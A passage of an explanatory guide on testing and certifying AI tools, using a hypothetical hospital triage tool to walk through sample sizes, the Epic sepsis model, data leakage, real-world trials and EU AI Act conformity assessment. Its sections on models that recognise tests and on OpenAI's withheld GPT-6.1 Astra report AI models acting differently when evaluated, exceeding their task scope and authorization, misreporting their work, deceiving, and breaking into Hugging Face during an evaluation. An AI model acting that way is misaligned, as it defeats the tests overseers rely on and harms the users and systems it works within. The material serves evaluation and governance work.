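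A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet, then 55 vehicles, had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Even 275 million miles would have been enough only if no deaths occurred. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same 100 cars would have had to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would have taken about 400 years.

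The fleet sizes are out of date, but rarer failures still take larger samples to measure. Kalra and Paddock point out that the better a system is, the harder it is to prove how good it is. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would have been enough to test the injury rate. Developers can therefore measure milder, more frequent failures, but they then have to argue that these predict the fatal ones.

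The provider of a hospital tool, unlike a carmaker, can search old records for emergencies instead of waiting for them to happen. But if a particular heart condition turns up once in 10,000 visits, finding 299 examples would still take records of about three million visits. The provider would have to pool records from many hospitals, use invented cases and say so, or state in the instructions that the miss rate for that condition is unknown. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions to give the tested level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, and Article 15 requires them to declare the accuracy measures.

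### The Epic sepsis model

A developer's test can be done correctly and still mislead a hospital. The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospitals for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

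The researchers reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers measured an area under the curve (AUC, the same quantity as the C statistic) of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. The alerts that matter to a doctor are those for patients with sepsis who have not already received timely antibiotics, and the model identified only 183 such patients.

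The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives researcher Karandeep Singh's explanation for why Epic's figures were so much better. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

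Epic's figure didn't measure what hospitals wanted to know. A buyer could only have discovered this by learning how Epic had defined the outcome, which an AUC on an information sheet doesn't show. This makes the case more useful for thinking about fault than if the numbers had simply been inflated.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model at other hospitals, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

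Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems, using scores produced in live operation. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and it performed better than the old version at every site.

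Several details in the 2026 study would still matter to a hospital:

- Each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the results don't apply to a hospital that installs it untuned.
- The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many more cases or drown in alerts.
- At that setting, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis.
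- Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. That removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases from the results, depending on the site.
- At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients at some point before onset. But when the team counted each 15-minute score separately, the figure was 19%.

The test at the Michigan site left out nearly a third of the patients with sepsis, those who became ill early. A plan written in advance would have to state whether such patients count as misses, and from the patient's point of view they probably should.

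By Epic's account, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out.

### When test data leak into development

A test measures how a tool performs on new cases only if the tool hasn't already learned from them. If it has, it can score well because it memorized the answers. This problem is called contamination, or data leakage, and it often happens by accident.

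Nguyen's 418,025 visits came from 201,214 patients, about two visits each. If a developer set aside a random fifth of such visits for testing, many patients would appear in both the training and test data. The tool might then rely on patient histories from the training data instead of the symptoms. Splitting the data by patient avoids this, and holding back whole hospitals or later years makes the test harder.

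Leakage can also come through the inputs. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues list the use of this predictor among the possible reasons for the model's poor performance elsewhere.

An unusually good score is a reason to check for this kind of problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, found AUCs from 0.642 to 0.991. The reviewers suggest that the 0.991 may reflect leakage or overfitting (learning the quirks of one dataset), though they call this speculative. They found no prospective or randomised trials, and no evidence yet of direct benefits such as fewer deaths.

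US federal agencies face a version of the problem when they buy a system they can't inspect. In his memorandum, Vought tells them to test it anyway, for example by sending it queries and checking the outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting back the results. Handing over the data is convenient, but the agency then has to trust the vendor to run the test honestly, and it shouldn't assume the same cases will be new to the system's next version.

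Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, which may include anything on the public internet. Publishing test questions lets other researchers check a result, but the questions may then end up in the training data of later models.

### When the test doesn't match the use

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases for comparing systems. Even a clean, large benchmark may be a poor guide to how a system performs in a particular use. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four urgency levels, and acknowledge that an ordinary conversation might have produced more hedged advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to their study, takes up this objection. But real users tend to leave out symptoms, which would make the task harder than it was with the test's tidy descriptions. For the fictional tool,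 the closest match to real use is what nurses typed on busy nights, including their spelling mistakes.

Hospitals also differ from one another and change over time. The second Epic model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of large specialist centres, where cases were more complicated and sepsis tended to start later. In Boston, the severity index got steadily better on average at ranking patients over the years, but it did not improve for the oldest. Its C statistic rose from 0.795 to 0.834 for patients aged 18 to 64 and stayed at about 0.75 for those aged 80 or over.

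Once the tool is in use, it can change the data used to evaluate it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and researchers later use those orders to help decide who had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, so a provider can't assume that a good result from 2026 will still hold in 2030. Some of these effects appear only in trials under real conditions.

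### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That is a safe assumption for a simple scoring formula, but not for systems built on large language models. Some of these models can detect from their input that they are probably being tested, and may behave better as a result.

Developers sometimes report that a model recognises when it is being tested, in the system cards (technical reports) they publish with new models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Later that month, Willison (2025) quoted the card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had tested it in three extreme scenarios where a model might, for instance, commit blackmail. It withheld the full results because the model showed many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios as tests, and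 Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real situation. The tests were also many similar variants of the same three stories, so the repeats were not new cases.

The problem continued in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its system card, reports that the model remarked on being tested about 30% more often than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them, and much less to a change in how it reasoned about tests. Counting such remarks is therefore a rough measure of how often a model recognises a test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic suspected of Haiku 4.5.

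None of these findings comes from a triage tool, and they mostly concern obviously staged situations. A provider whose tool contains a language model can reduce the risk that the model recognises a test by using real past records, in exactly the format the hospital's system will send, with no labels or odd details that reveal the test. It can also mix invented cases with real ones and compare the results. If the provider finds signs that the model recognised the test, it should report them next to the score, since the hospital would otherwise assume that the score shows how the tool will perform on the ward.

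## Trials in real conditions, impact assessments and the decision to release

By this stage the provider has run the triage tool on thousands of old patient records, but no nurse has acted on one of its rankings. Those tests measure the tool alone. Patients' outcomes will also depend on the nurses and the hospital's computers, and the provider can observe how all three work together only in a hospital.

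### Silent trials, pilots and controlled comparisons

In a silent trial, the tool scores every patient who arrives while the nurses work as usual and never see the scores. This shows how well the tool works with the data the hospital produces during live use. The old records may contain a blood pressure for every patient, but on a busy night a nurse might enter the reading ten minutes after the complaint, and the tool would have to rank the patient without it. A silent trial also measures accuracy more cleanly than later use does, because the scores can't influence which tests doctors order.

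The plan for a silent trial has to cover the case where the tool gives a very high score to a patient whom the nurse has left at the back of the queue. If a researcher is watching the scores live, saying nothing is hard to defend. The hospital can keep the scores hidden from everyone until the patients have gone home, or it can ask a doctor to check the highest ones and step in. Stepping in protects patients but makes the measurement slightly less reliable.

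In a pilot, nurses use the tool in actual care, on a few shifts and under extra supervision. The hospital can see how often they override the ranking and whether they still question it late at night. But a pilot is usually too small to confirm the miss rate. A hospital with 150 emergency visits a day sees about 4,500 patients in a month. If 6.1% of them are emergencies, as in Nguyen's Boston data, that is about 275 emergencies, fewer than the 299 needed to support a claimed miss rate of 1% even if the tool misses none.

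A controlled comparison measures how patients fare with and without the tool. Hospitals need one because they cannot work out the accuracy of nurses and tool together from the accuracy of each alone. Suppose the tool flags 90 of 100 emergencies, the nurses act on all its flags, and nurses working alone would have spotted 8 of the 10 it misses. If they stay as alert as before, the hospital misses 2 emergencies. If they come to trust the tool and look less closely at patients it ranks low, they might spot only 3 of the 10, and the hospital would miss 7, even though the tool's benchmark score would be the same.

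The hospital can't easily compare individual patients, because they share one queue and moving one up moves others down. It could instead randomly choose the weeks in which nurses use the tool. If 14% of emergencies currently wait too long and the hospital hopes to cut this to 10%, by a standard calculation it would need about 1,000 emergencies with the tool and 1,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That would take this hospital seven to eight months. Randomizing by week would make the trial longer, because patients who arrive in the same week can be affected by the same flu outbreak or staff shortage.

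### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, allows a provider to run such a test alone or with a deployer. The article originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The July 2026 amendment extended it to products such as medical devices, so it now covers the triage tool under either classification. The rules on clinical studies of medical devices and on ethical review still apply. Even a silent trial probably counts as real-world testing, because the tool runs on live patients outside a laboratory.

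The provider must meet these conditions, among others. Those from the time limit onwards follow the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024:

- It writes a plan covering the test's objectives, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the national market surveillance authority.
- The authority approves the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.
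- It registers the test in an EU database, with special arrangements for areas such as policing and border control.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- The people tested give informed consent under Article 61, after learning what the test is for, how long it lasts and how to have the system's output reversed or disregarded. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police testing has an exception where asking for consent would defeat the test.
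- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.
- The provider remains liable for any damage the test causes.

The rule on tacit approval matters for fault because a provider might later cite its approval as a sign of care, even though approval by silence doesn't show that any official read the plan.

Consent is a serious obstacle to trials in an emergency department because some patients, such as those who are unconscious, can't give it. A trial that includes only people who can consent leaves out many of the sickest patients, so its results will come from a less sick population than the one the tool is for. EU medical-device law allows consent after the fact in some emergency studies, but Article 61 of the AI Act has no such provision, and it isn't obvious how the two laws apply together.

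Although a nurse can disregard a ranking at any moment, the three hours a patient has already waited because of it cannot be reversed. A careful plan would therefore have a nurse recheck low-ranked patients at fixed intervals, for instance every 20 minutes.

The time limit restricts how many cases a trial can collect. The provider needs about 1,200 emergencies among patients aged 80 or over. With Boston's mix of patients, a hospital with 150 visits a day sees about 830 of these a year, so one hospital could not supply enough even in twelve months. Three hospitals of that size could supply enough in six months.

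Vehicles, aircraft and some other products have their own safety laws, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. A new Article 60a covers AI testing in these products. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states can choose whether to allow such tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework with detailed requirements and notify the European Commission of it before putting it into effect.

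### Regulatory sandboxes

An AI regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with a public authority. Since the July 2026 amendment, any plan for real-world testing forms part of the sandbox plan. The authority advises the provider on what the law requires and can suspend the testing if a significant risk emerges and no effective safeguard is possible.

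Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the authority can't fine a provider for breaching the Act if the provider keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them were actively involved and gave guidance on compliance. It doesn't cover claims for damages, so a patient injured during the test can still sue under ordinary liability law.

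Suppose the triage provider shows the authority its failed result for patients aged 80 or over, and they agree that a nurse will recheck those patients. If one of those patients is harmed anyway, the authority can't fine the provider. The provider also has a good argument in court that it took reasonable care, though the court doesn't have to accept it. If the provider had withheld the failed result, it would struggle to claim good faith.

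At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the provider did and the results. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the report "positively into account", which should speed up the conformity assessment. The report could also help an injured patient's lawyer show what the provider had learned by a certain date.

Article 59 also lets some sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for other purposes. They must be working on certain public-interest systems, including ones that improve healthcare, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for the task. The processing must not lead to decisions about the people concerned, so a provider could use this permission to test a system on old records or in a silent trial, but not to reorder a real waiting list.

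### Impact assessments in the EU and in US agencies

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some other deployers to write a fundamental rights assessment. In the US, Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to write an impact assessment for every high-impact use.

| Item | AI Act, Article 27 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | Intended purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now |
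| Extent of use | Period and frequency | Not a separate item |
| People affected | Categories of people and groups | The public, with details of legally protected groups in the data where relevant |
| Harm | Specific risks to those groups | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using AI and of not using it |
| Data and model | Not an item | Quality and fitness for the purpose |
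| Human oversight | How the deployer will carry it out | A separate requirement, outside the assessment |
| If harm occurs | Countermeasures, internal governance and complaints | Planned mitigation; appeals are a separate requirement |
| Costs | Not an item | Direct costs and expected savings |
| Independent review | Not an item | A reviewer in the agency who took no part in development |
| Acceptance of risk | No named person | Signature of the person accepting the risk |
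| Reporting | Results go to the market surveillance authority | The agency documents compliance and reports to OMB |
| Updating | When an item changes or goes out of date | Periodically and after significant modifications |

The EU assessment covers the hospital's own patients and procedures. It doesn't cover whether the tool works, because the provider is supposed to have shown that in its conformity assessment. M-25-21 requires a federal agency to assess whether the AI works and whether it is better than the existing process. This makes sense because the agency often has no EU-style assessment by the provider to rely on.

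Article 27 covers systems that are high-risk because of Annex III. A hospital whose triage tool is a medical device could argue that the tool is high-risk only under the product rules, so no rights assessment is due. According to the recitals of the July 2026 amendment, a system can fall under both sets of rules, so this argument would be risky. Writing the assessment would also make it harder to call the hospital careless, because the hospital would have asked in advance who could be hurt.

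If a hospital's assessment names older patients as a group at risk, the hospital can't later say it was unaware of the risk. In a US agency, the reviewer's comments must go to the person who accepts the risk before that person signs, so an investigator can check whether the signatory received a warning, but not whether they understood it.

### Testing, pilots and waivers under M-25-21

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in real use, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. This applies even when the vendor keeps the model secret and the agency can test it only through queries or with the vendor's help. Vought encourages agencies to test purchased systems in real conditions and check that vendors haven't trained them on the test data.

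The other minimum practices are monitoring, operator training, human oversight, human review and appeals for people affected, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe. For the triage tool, this could be a rule that sends a patient to a nurse whenever a vital sign is missing.

Small, short pilots that the chief AI officer has certified are exempt from these practices, but the agency must track each certification centrally and still follow the practices where practicable. When possible, people must get enough notice to make an informed choice about taking part. A veterans' hospital could therefore try the triage tool on real patients without approval from outside the agency, and the memorandum sets no maximum length for a pilot. The EU's rules for real-world tests are much stricter about both approval and length.

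The chief AI officer can waive any of these practices only on the basis of a risk assessment of the specific system and its setting, and can't delegate the decision. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency generally also publishes a summary.

A waiver shows that a named official considered the missing safeguard and had reasons for omitting it. Even if those reasons turn out to be poor, the agency can't claim that it overlooked the safeguard. Vought notes that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so an injured patient couldn't sue just because an agency broke it. The patient's lawyer could still try to use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

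### Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has applied its safeguards. Article 9 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be acceptable. The Act doesn't define an acceptable level or specify who in the company decides.

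M-25-21 requires a named individual at "the lowest appropriate level" in the agency to accept the risk, and encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the results of the AI use. That official will understand the work, but may also be the person who most wants the tool released. The independent review partly corrects for this, though the reviewer works for the same agency.

For the triage tool there are really two decisions, since the provider decides to sell it and the hospital decides to switch it on. Each sign-off should record:

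- the exact version and the patients it is for
- the results against the thresholds set in advance, including any failures
- the residual risk in numbers that a non-statistician can understand
- the alternatives considered, and why the signatory rejected them
- any objections from staff, in their own words
- what would make the signatory withdraw the tool
- the signatory's name and role, the date, and the documents they read

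In the provider's test, the tool missed 3 of 150 emergencies among patients aged 80 or over. "Performance in the 80+ subgroup not fully established" is an accurate summary of that result, but it leaves out how many emergencies the tool could miss in use. If the true rate is 2%, the tool would miss about 17 a year at a hospital with 830 such emergencies. At the upper bound of 5% it would miss about 41, compared with about 8 at the 1% limit. A manager who signs a document containing these figures can't easily claim later that the risk was unclear.

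The manager might reply that nurses do worse. In Boston, they gave too low a priority to 11.1% of critical patients in this age group, which would be about 92 patients a year at this hospital. If the tool really cut that to 17, withholding it would do more harm than releasing it. But the two rates aren't comparable, because Nguyen and the provider define a miss differently. The nurses will also be working with the tool, not separately from it. A controlled comparison could settle this dispute.

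The case for delaying release is strongest when the tool has failed a threshold set in advance, the harm can't be undone, and a few more months of testing would probably resolve the uncertainty. All three conditions hold for the triage tool when it is used on the oldest patients. The provider could still sell it for younger adults, with a technical block on its use for older patients, and keep scoring older patients without displaying the results until it has enough cases.

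### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out more complex tasks without human help, in October 2026. It cancelled the release in late September after internal tests, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorization, or for how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests also found more deception than in the previous model.

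Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. The two may be hard to separate, since a model that keeps trying when blocked is more useful but also more likely to get around a deliberate restriction. Beaumont describes the release as delayed, whereas CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) describes it as scrapped.

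Jain's statement gives no score or threshold, so it doesn't show how narrowly the model failed. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, and it had deleted a customer's files without permission and reported that all was well, the customer's lawyers could have used the test results to argue that OpenAI knew about both tendencies.

A company can also commit in advance to act on a particular test result. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. A manager who wants to release such a model has to argue against a threshold the company set earlier, which is harder than arguing about a result when no threshold was set.

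A model can cause harm even when it is withheld from customers. The same post refers to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards.

### What the provider learns after release

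Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for systematically collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about problems.

Missed emergencies are easy to overlook, because nothing on the screen shows that a low score was wrong. The hospital has to look for them, for example by listing each month the patients who scored low but reached intensive care within 24 hours. Doctors can review each case, but it takes longer to tell whether the rate is too high. If the tool missed exactly 1% of emergencies among the oldest patients, this hospital would expect about 8 misses a year and would see 14 or more in only about 4% of years. Fourteen misses in a year would therefore be a reasonable alarm level, but the hospital might take most of a year to reach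 it. A provider that pools data from 20 hospitals could notice a high rate within weeks.

If the provider has reason to think that the system breaches the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority.

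A serious incident, as Osborne Clarke's text defines it, is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters for the triage tool, since it only suggests an order and a nurse decides whom to call. Under Article 73 of the 2024 text, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

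| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure disrupted, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It would have to report the damage to the 58-year-old woman's heart within the 15-day limit. But if the tool is a medical device, the provider reports such an injury under the medical-device rules, and Article 73 applies only to breaches of fundamental rights.

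After reporting, the provider must investigate. Before it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Adjusting the model the same evening it misses a heart attack, as an engineer would naturally want to do, could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The provider can avoid this by telling the authority at once and keeping a copy of the version that failed. In the meantime, the hospital can stop using the rankings.

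US agencies must likewise monitor their high-impact systems for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or its setting. They must have a plan for suspending a system that performs badly, and they must stop using any system whose risks they can't adequately reduce.

Each report also adds to what the provider knows. Before the first complaint, the provider may have had no reason to suspect that the tool ranked heart attacks too low, but after five it would have to explain why it left the tool running.

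## The EU conformity assessment, step by step

The triage provider now has test results, a list of remaining risks and a plan for monitoring the tool after release. Before it sells the tool in the EU, it must also show that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the articles in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the provider:

1. builds the system to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15
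2. sets up a quality management system (Article 17)
3. writes the technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV)
4. works out which assessment procedure applies and completes it (Article 43)
5. signs the EU declaration of conformity (Article 47)
6. adds the CE marking (Article 48)
7. registers the system, if Annex III lists its use (Article 49)
8. keeps the records for ten years (Article 18)

### The requirements

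| Article | What it requires | What the triage provider could show |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Compliance with the other articles, given the intended purpose and the state of the art | A comparison with published results for other triage tools |
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life, covering foreseeable misuse and vulnerable groups | Entries for muted vital signs in the oldest patients and for use on children |
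| 10 | Suitable training, validation and testing data | Where the records came from, and why so few emergencies involve patients aged 80 or over |
| 11 | Technical documentation, written before release and kept up to date | The file itself |
| 12 | Automatic logs of relevant events | Each score, with its time, inputs and software version |
| 13 | Instructions that let deployers interpret and use the output properly | Miss rates by age group, with the uncertainty |
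| 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | A button that turns the ranking off, and a warning about trusting it too much |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Results against the thresholds, plus tests with missing readings and attempted tampering |

Accuracy only has to be "appropriate" and data "sufficiently representative", so two competent engineers could read Article 15 and disagree about whether the tool passes. Technical standards are supposed to settle many such questions.

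Even without a standard, Article 42 provides that a system is presumed to meet the part of Article 10 about local conditions if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it will be used. A provider that used records from crowded public hospitals could rely on this presumption when selling to another such hospital, but it would still have to show that its data contained enough older patients.

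### The quality management system

A quality management system is the set of written policies, procedures and instructions a company uses to control its work. Article 17 lists thirteen things it must cover, including design control, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping, and which tests to run before, during and after development and how often. The company must also set out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each of these.

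This matters for fault because the company is writing rules for itself. Suppose its procedure requires a fresh test on older patients after every change to the model, and the team skips that test to meet a release date. At least to show that something went wrong, a patient's lawyer would no longer need to argue about what a reasonable company would have done, because the company itself had decided that the test was necessary.

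The quality system must be proportionate to the size of the company. Since July 2026, all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may comply with some elements in a simplified way, which previously only the very smallest could do. The European Commission must issue guidelines on which elements qualify. Companies that already run a quality system under other EU product law, such as medical device makers, can add the AI Act's elements to it.

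### The technical documentation

The technical documentation has to demonstrate that the system complies, and give authorities and notified bodies enough information to check. Annex IV's list of contents includes:

- the system's version and intended purpose
- the main design choices, the assumptions about the people it will be used on, and any trade-offs
- where the data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
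- the test procedures, measures and logs, with "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons"
- the accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
- why the chosen measures suit the system
- the changes made over the system's life

The triage provider therefore can't include the overall miss rate of 0.4% and leave out the failed result for patients aged 80 or over. Annex IV requires all test reports and accuracy by group, so the omission would breach both requirements. It is less clear whether "all" covers tests of early versions that the provider abandoned. Keeping those reports is safer, since they show when the weakness first appeared.

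The July 2026 amendment also changed Article 11 to let small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified manner. The Commission must create a form for this, and notified bodies must accept it. The firms still have to address the same elements, but a shorter file may leave an investigator with less to work from.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

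A provider can meet the requirements in any way that works, but following a harmonised standard makes compliance easier to prove. European standards bodies draft these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to explain why the system falls short.

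The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. A standard might specify how to calculate a miss rate but not how many older patients to test. A provider that followed it would be presumed to have calculated the rate properly, but would still have to justify using 150 cases.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can write common specifications instead, provided no suitable standard exists or is expected within a reasonable period. Following them creates the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

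If neither is available, the provider has to describe in detail how it met each requirement. An international standard may still be useful evidence of good practice, but it creates no presumption of conformity unless the EU has adopted it through this process.

### Choosing the procedure

Article 43 determines who does the assessment.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
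| Biometrics, and the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics, and the standards and specifications don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | Annex VII | Yes |
| Biometrics, where the Commission published the standard with a restriction | Annex VII for the restricted part | Yes, for that part |
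| Product in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, whether or not Annex III also lists its use | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on that law |
| Product in Section B of Annex I, such as a car, an aircraft or, since July 2026, a machine | The product's own law; Article 43 doesn't apply | Depends on that law |

The biometric systems covered here identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. If the system is for police, immigration authorities, asylum authorities or EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

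Without a standard, a company selling emotion-recognition software must use an outside assessor. A company selling software that rejects job applicants can assess itself whether or not a standard exists, but without one it has no agreed criteria to apply.

Some biometric systems will come under the European Commission's AI Office, for example where one company builds both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, Article 75 as amended makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays.

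In exceptional cases, Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a system onto its national market before the assessment is complete, for example to protect life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, and the permission is temporary. For products in Section A, only the exceptions in the product's own law apply.

### Which procedure the triage tool follows

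If the triage tool isn't a medical device, the provider assesses it through internal control, which requires no outside review before the tool reaches patients. Internal control applies because emergency triage is a listed high-risk use outside biometrics.

The tool is probably a medical device that needs an outside assessor. If so, the provider follows the medical-device procedure, and a notified body checks the device and AI requirements in one assessment. The July 2026 amendment settled this by adding a rule to Article 43(3) that systems covered by both a product law and Annex III follow the product law's procedure.

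The same rule seems to cover a triage tool in the lowest device class. Its provider would follow the device procedure and, in most cases, still assess its own tool. So whether anyone independent examines the tool depends largely on its device class, which the provider initially determines.

The amendment also expanded the assessment of products to include the quality management system required by Article 17 and audits after approval. Before, Article 43(3) mentioned only the AI requirements and some of a notified body's powers to examine data and models.

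Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Until these exist, the manufacturer cannot avoid an outside assessor.

The amendment took machinery out of this system by moving it to Section B of Annex I, so the maker of an industrial robot with an AI safety function will mainly follow the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and they must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, quality management and incident reporting. According to the EU's recitals, the aim is to avoid overlap while keeping a consistent level of protection. The Commission can also limit specific AI Act duties for other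 products where a product law already protects people at least as well.

### The three checks of internal control

Annex VI fits on half a page. The provider must:

1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements
3. verify that the design and development process, and the monitoring after release, are consistent with the documentation

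For the triage tool, the first check would mean going through the thirteen items and looking for evidence that staff follow the procedures. For example, a policy on incident reports is of little use if nobody has told the hospital where to send them.

The failed result should raise a problem at the second check, because the documentation claims a miss rate below 1% for all ages and the test didn't show this for patients aged 80 or over. A conscientious reviewer would stop the release or restrict the tool to younger adults. But the Act doesn't define "appropriate", so someone less careful could write that the tool's overall accuracy is appropriate.

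In the third check, the reviewer compares the file with what people did. The reviewer might find that the documentation describes tests on version 2.3 when the company is about to ship version 2.4, or that an engineer deleted incomplete records although the data section says the team kept them. This check doesn't establish whether the documented choices were good ones. Epic's analysis for its first sepsis model could have matched the documentation perfectly and still used a definition of sepsis that was a poor one for hospitals.

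Annex VI doesn't require new tests, a separate assessment report or a reviewer from outside the development team. A provider that wants to prove later that it took the checks seriously should have someone other than the developers do them, and should record what that person read, questioned and had corrected.

### What a notified body examines

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice. The application includes the quality system documents, the technical documentation and a declaration that the provider hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to seek out a lenient one.

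The notified body examines the quality management system and decides whether it satisfies Article 17. It also examines the technical documentation, and it has further powers when the documents aren't enough:

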